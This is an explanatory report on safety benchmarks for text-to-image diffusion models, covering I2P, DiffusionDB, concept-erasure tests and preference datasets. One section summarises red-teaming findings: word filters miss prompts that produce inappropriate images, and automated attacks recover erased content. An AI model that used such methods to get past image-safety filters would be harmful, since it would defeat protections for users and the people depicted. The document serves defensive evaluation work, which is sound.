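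*Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* uses four sets of prompts: I2P, a second set from Lexica, a set from the forum 4chan and a set built from templates. *SPOT* (2026) tests its method for making image generation safer on I2P and another set of harmful prompts, and its harmless prompts are captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay and Semantic-Preserving Prompt Rewriting* (2024) cites DiffusionDB, but may mention the dataset without using it.

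One likely reason is that DiffusionDB's NSFW scores are too unreliable to pick out unsafe prompts, so researchers would have to sort the prompts by hand. I2P is small and labeled, and it lets researchers compare their results with earlier work.

### Where did I2P come from?

In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues wanted to measure how often image generators produce inappropriate pictures. They first tried prompts from a language-model benchmark, but many of the resulting images contained little more than random letters, so they needed text that people had written to describe a picture.

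In September and October 2022, they searched Lexica for 26 words and phrases in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each search, they took the prompts of the top 250 images. This gave up to 6,500 results, which came to 4,703 prompts after they removed duplicates. Lexica ranked images by how closely CLIP matched them to the search term, so a prompt could enter the set because its image looked violent, even if the prompt contained no mention of violence.

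To label the prompts, the team made ten new images from each one with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran two classifiers on them: Q16, which checks for a wide range of inappropriate content, and NudeNet, which checks for nudity. Each prompt's label is the percentage of its images that at least one classifier flagged as inappropriate. The labels describe what one model produced from the prompt, which may not be what the user wanted. Overall, the classifiers flagged 39% of the images, and the share ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images.

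I2P is not a subset of DiffusionDB, but the two probably share many prompts, because I2P's prompts came from Lexica, which took them from the same Discord server. Nobody appears to have published a count of the shared prompts, though anyone could make one by matching the texts, since both datasets are public. I2P may also include prompts that DiffusionDB lacks, for example if Lexica copied messages that moderators deleted before the DiffusionDB team's export.

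The second Lexica set is smaller, with 404 prompts that another team kept after searching the site for 66 keywords. *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* (2024) describes this set and reuses both sets to test video generators. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) still uses the 404 prompts, along with 220 from I2P.

### How do researchers test concept erasure?

Schramowski and colleagues built I2P to test their own method, Safe Latent Diffusion. It adds a third noise estimate to the two that Stable Diffusion already makes at each step. The third is based on a list of unwanted content such as "violence" and "nudity", and the method steers away from it:

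*noise estimate = e₀ + g × [(e₁ − e₀) − m × (e₂ − e₀)]*

Here e₀ is the estimate without a prompt, e₁ is the estimate with the user's prompt, e₂ is the estimate with the unwanted content, and g is the guidance scale. The weight m varies across the image and is zero wherever the prompt doesn't seem to lead towards the unwanted content. Except at the strongest setting, the correction starts only after the first 7 to 15 steps, to preserve the overall composition.

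The strongest setting reduced the share of flagged images from 39% to 9%. Schramowski and colleagues say the classifiers wrongly flag harmless images at about that rate, so most of the remaining 9% may be false alarms, and the 39% would include some too.

Researchers still use I2P to test newer methods. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tried a more selective one on it. The user supplies examples of unwanted content, each paired with a safe alternative, such as "naked body" with "clothed person". The method checks whether the image is heading towards the unwanted content, finds the part affected, and steers only that part towards the alternative. The test had five steps:

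1. Choose unsafe prompts. The team took the 60 prompts with the highest Q16 scores from each I2P category, or 420 in total.
2. Generate an image from each prompt with the unmodified model, Stable Diffusion 1.4.
3. Generate the images again with erasure switched on.
4. Count the unsafe images. Qwen3-VL, a model that can answer questions about pictures, sorted each one as safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe or not relevant. The "safety rate" is the share in the first two groups.
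5. Generate images from harmless COCO captions, to check whether erasure has damaged the model's ordinary output.

The table shows the safety rates, and how often Qwen3-VL agreed with people who had sorted a sample of images.

| I2P category | Safety rate before | Safety rate after | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 68.3% | 98.3% | 93.0% |
| Violence | 36.7% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Self-harm | 43.3% | 58.3% | 82.1% |
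| Shocking | 15.0% | 93.3% | 76.2% |
| Illegal activity | 31.7% | 46.7% | 88.4% |
| Harassment | 25.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Hate | 25.0% | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| **Average** | **35.0%** | **73.6%** | |

The method worked very well for sexual and shocking images but much less well for illegal activity, where acceptable images rose only from 19 to 28 out of 60. With so few prompts per category, sampling error alone could shift the percentage of acceptable images by about 12 points either way.

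Kil and colleagues report the check on harmless captions only for a version that erased nudity. The CLIP score, which measures how well images match their captions, fell from 0.268 to 0.263. They also used the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to measure how far the images had drifted from the original model's. Their method scored 6.31, against 18.46 for the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion (lower is better). These figures don't show how erasing the other six categories would affect harmless images.

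Whether a safety method appears to work can depend on how its images are judged. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion cut the share of images flagged by the original classifiers in the self-harm category from 40% to 7%. But when Kil and colleagues tested it on their 60 self-harm prompts, the safety rate fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. They count an image as a failure if it shows nothing relevant to the prompt, whereas older classifiers often accept meaningless noise as safe. This may explain much of the difference, although the prompts also differed.

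### What has red-teaming found?

Three members of the I2P team later looked for prompts that a simple filter would miss. In *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks*, Brack, Schramowski and Kersting (2023) checked I2P against a list of 800 words banned by the image generator Midjourney. The list would have blocked 34% of the prompts, and it would have blocked sexual prompts at almost four times the rate of hateful ones. About 1,100 prompts passed the filter even though at least half of their images were inappropriate. The researchers concluded that a word list can be at most a first layer of protection.

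Over 100 of those 1,100 prompts were about public figures, and 80 were related to Donald Trump. Most of the images showed people in situations that could damage their reputations, much like the prompts about politicians in DiffusionDB. Brack and colleagues describe these images as generally safe by themselves but say they may be inappropriate in context. A classifier that checks only the image would have trouble identifying them.

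Other researchers use automated attacks, which search for prompts that recover content a method was meant to erase. In *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested their method on three sets of such prompts. Erasure reduced the attacks' success rates from 64% to 91% on the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 to between 7% and 15%. On the full I2P set, which contains no deliberate attacks, the share of flagged images fell from 35.6% to 5.2%. Erasure therefore helps against deliberate attacks, but a low rate on ordinary user prompts doesn't guarantee an equally low rate under attack.

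### Are real users' prompts a good test?

The best argument for real prompts is that they reveal harms nobody planned to test for. Few I2P prompts are toxic as text, and a prompt's toxicity is only weakly correlated with how many inappropriate images it produces (a rank correlation of 0.22, where 1 would be perfect). For example, Brack and colleagues found that harmless-sounding descriptions of women often produced nudes. A researcher writing test prompts from a list of forbidden topics would probably have missed this, because the problem comes from what the model learned to associate with ordinary words.

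Real prompts also have the length and style of users' requests. But people wrote these for the first version of Stable Diffusion, and results on that model may not carry over to newer ones. When Kil and colleagues applied their method to Stable Diffusion 3, the average safety rate on I2P rose from 41.2% to 65.0%, a smaller gain than on version 1.4.

The labels are a more serious problem. Schramowski and colleagues assigned categories by search term, and many I2P prompts rarely produce anything unsafe. *Aegis2.0* (2025), which includes a test of a safety filter on I2P, therefore uses only prompts with more than 50% nudity in their images. This selection makes sense, but two papers can both report results "on I2P" after using quite different prompts.

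Even results for the whole set can disagree. Schramowski et al. and Cai et al. both ran it through unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. Schramowski et al.'s classifiers flagged 40% of the images in the hate category and 35% in the sexual category, while Cai et al. reported 21% and 55%. Cai et al. used Q16 without NudeNet for these figures, but dropping a classifier can't explain the higher sexual figure. Differences in how the teams generated the images or set up Q16 must account for at least some of the gap. Comparisons of erasure methods are therefore safer within a paper than across papers.

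I2P's seven categories also leave out copyright and most political content. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to fix both the labels and the coverage. They started with 12,251 prompts, some from I2P and other existing benchmarks, and had GPT-4o rewrite them all to clarify their meaning. After removing near-duplicates, they used GPT-4o to assign categories and checked its choices by hand. They then generated images with two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and kept only prompts that produced the intended kind of unsafe content. This left 6,432 prompts in 14 subcategories.

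In their comparison, 74% of the images from the new benchmark were unsafe, compared with 32% for I2P. They argue that prompts in the older sets often produce unsafe images only because the wording is ambiguous and the model's output is random, which makes those sets unreliable for testing.

Some of that advantage is by design, since the team discarded prompts that didn't work. This selection also complicates their finding that more capable models are riskier. Stable Diffusion 3 produced at least one unsafe image out of two for 92% of the prompts, compared with 79% for version 1.4. But the team had used Stable Diffusion 3 to select the prompts, so its rate was bound to be high. Other capable models that weren't used in the selection also had rates close to 90%, which suggests that the selection doesn't fully explain the finding.

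The rewriting also has a drawback, because it removed much of the prompts' ambiguity. An ambiguous prompt that unexpectedly produces a disturbing image is a poor test of whether a model refuses clear requests for harm, but an ordinary user might type one. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is better for testing deliberate misuse across many categories, and I2P is still useful for testing accidental harm, provided that someone checks the images.

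### How has preference learning used DiffusionDB?

DiffusionDB's prompts had a more direct use in ImageReward, a 2023 model that scores images by how much people are likely to prefer them. Its developers used an algorithm to choose 10,000 varied prompts from DiffusionDB, with several images for each, and annotators ranked the images made from the same prompt. The final dataset had 8,878 prompts and about 137,000 comparisons between pairs of images. The work had a small safety component because annotators considered whether an image was harmful, as well as whether it matched the prompt and looked good.

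Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPD v2), also from 2023, combined prompts from DiffusionDB with COCO captions. Its developers used ChatGPT to clean up the DiffusionDB prompts because they often contained conflicting style words. The dataset contains about 798,000 human choices between images, but that total doesn't measure how many prompts came from DiffusionDB.

Safety research may also have used some DiffusionDB prompts as harmless examples. *SafeEditor* (2025), which describes a model that edits unsafe images after they have been generated, combines 21,753 unsafe prompts from other collections with 5,500 prompts from HPD v2 that are all labelled as safe. Some of the HPD v2 prompts may originally have come from DiffusionDB.
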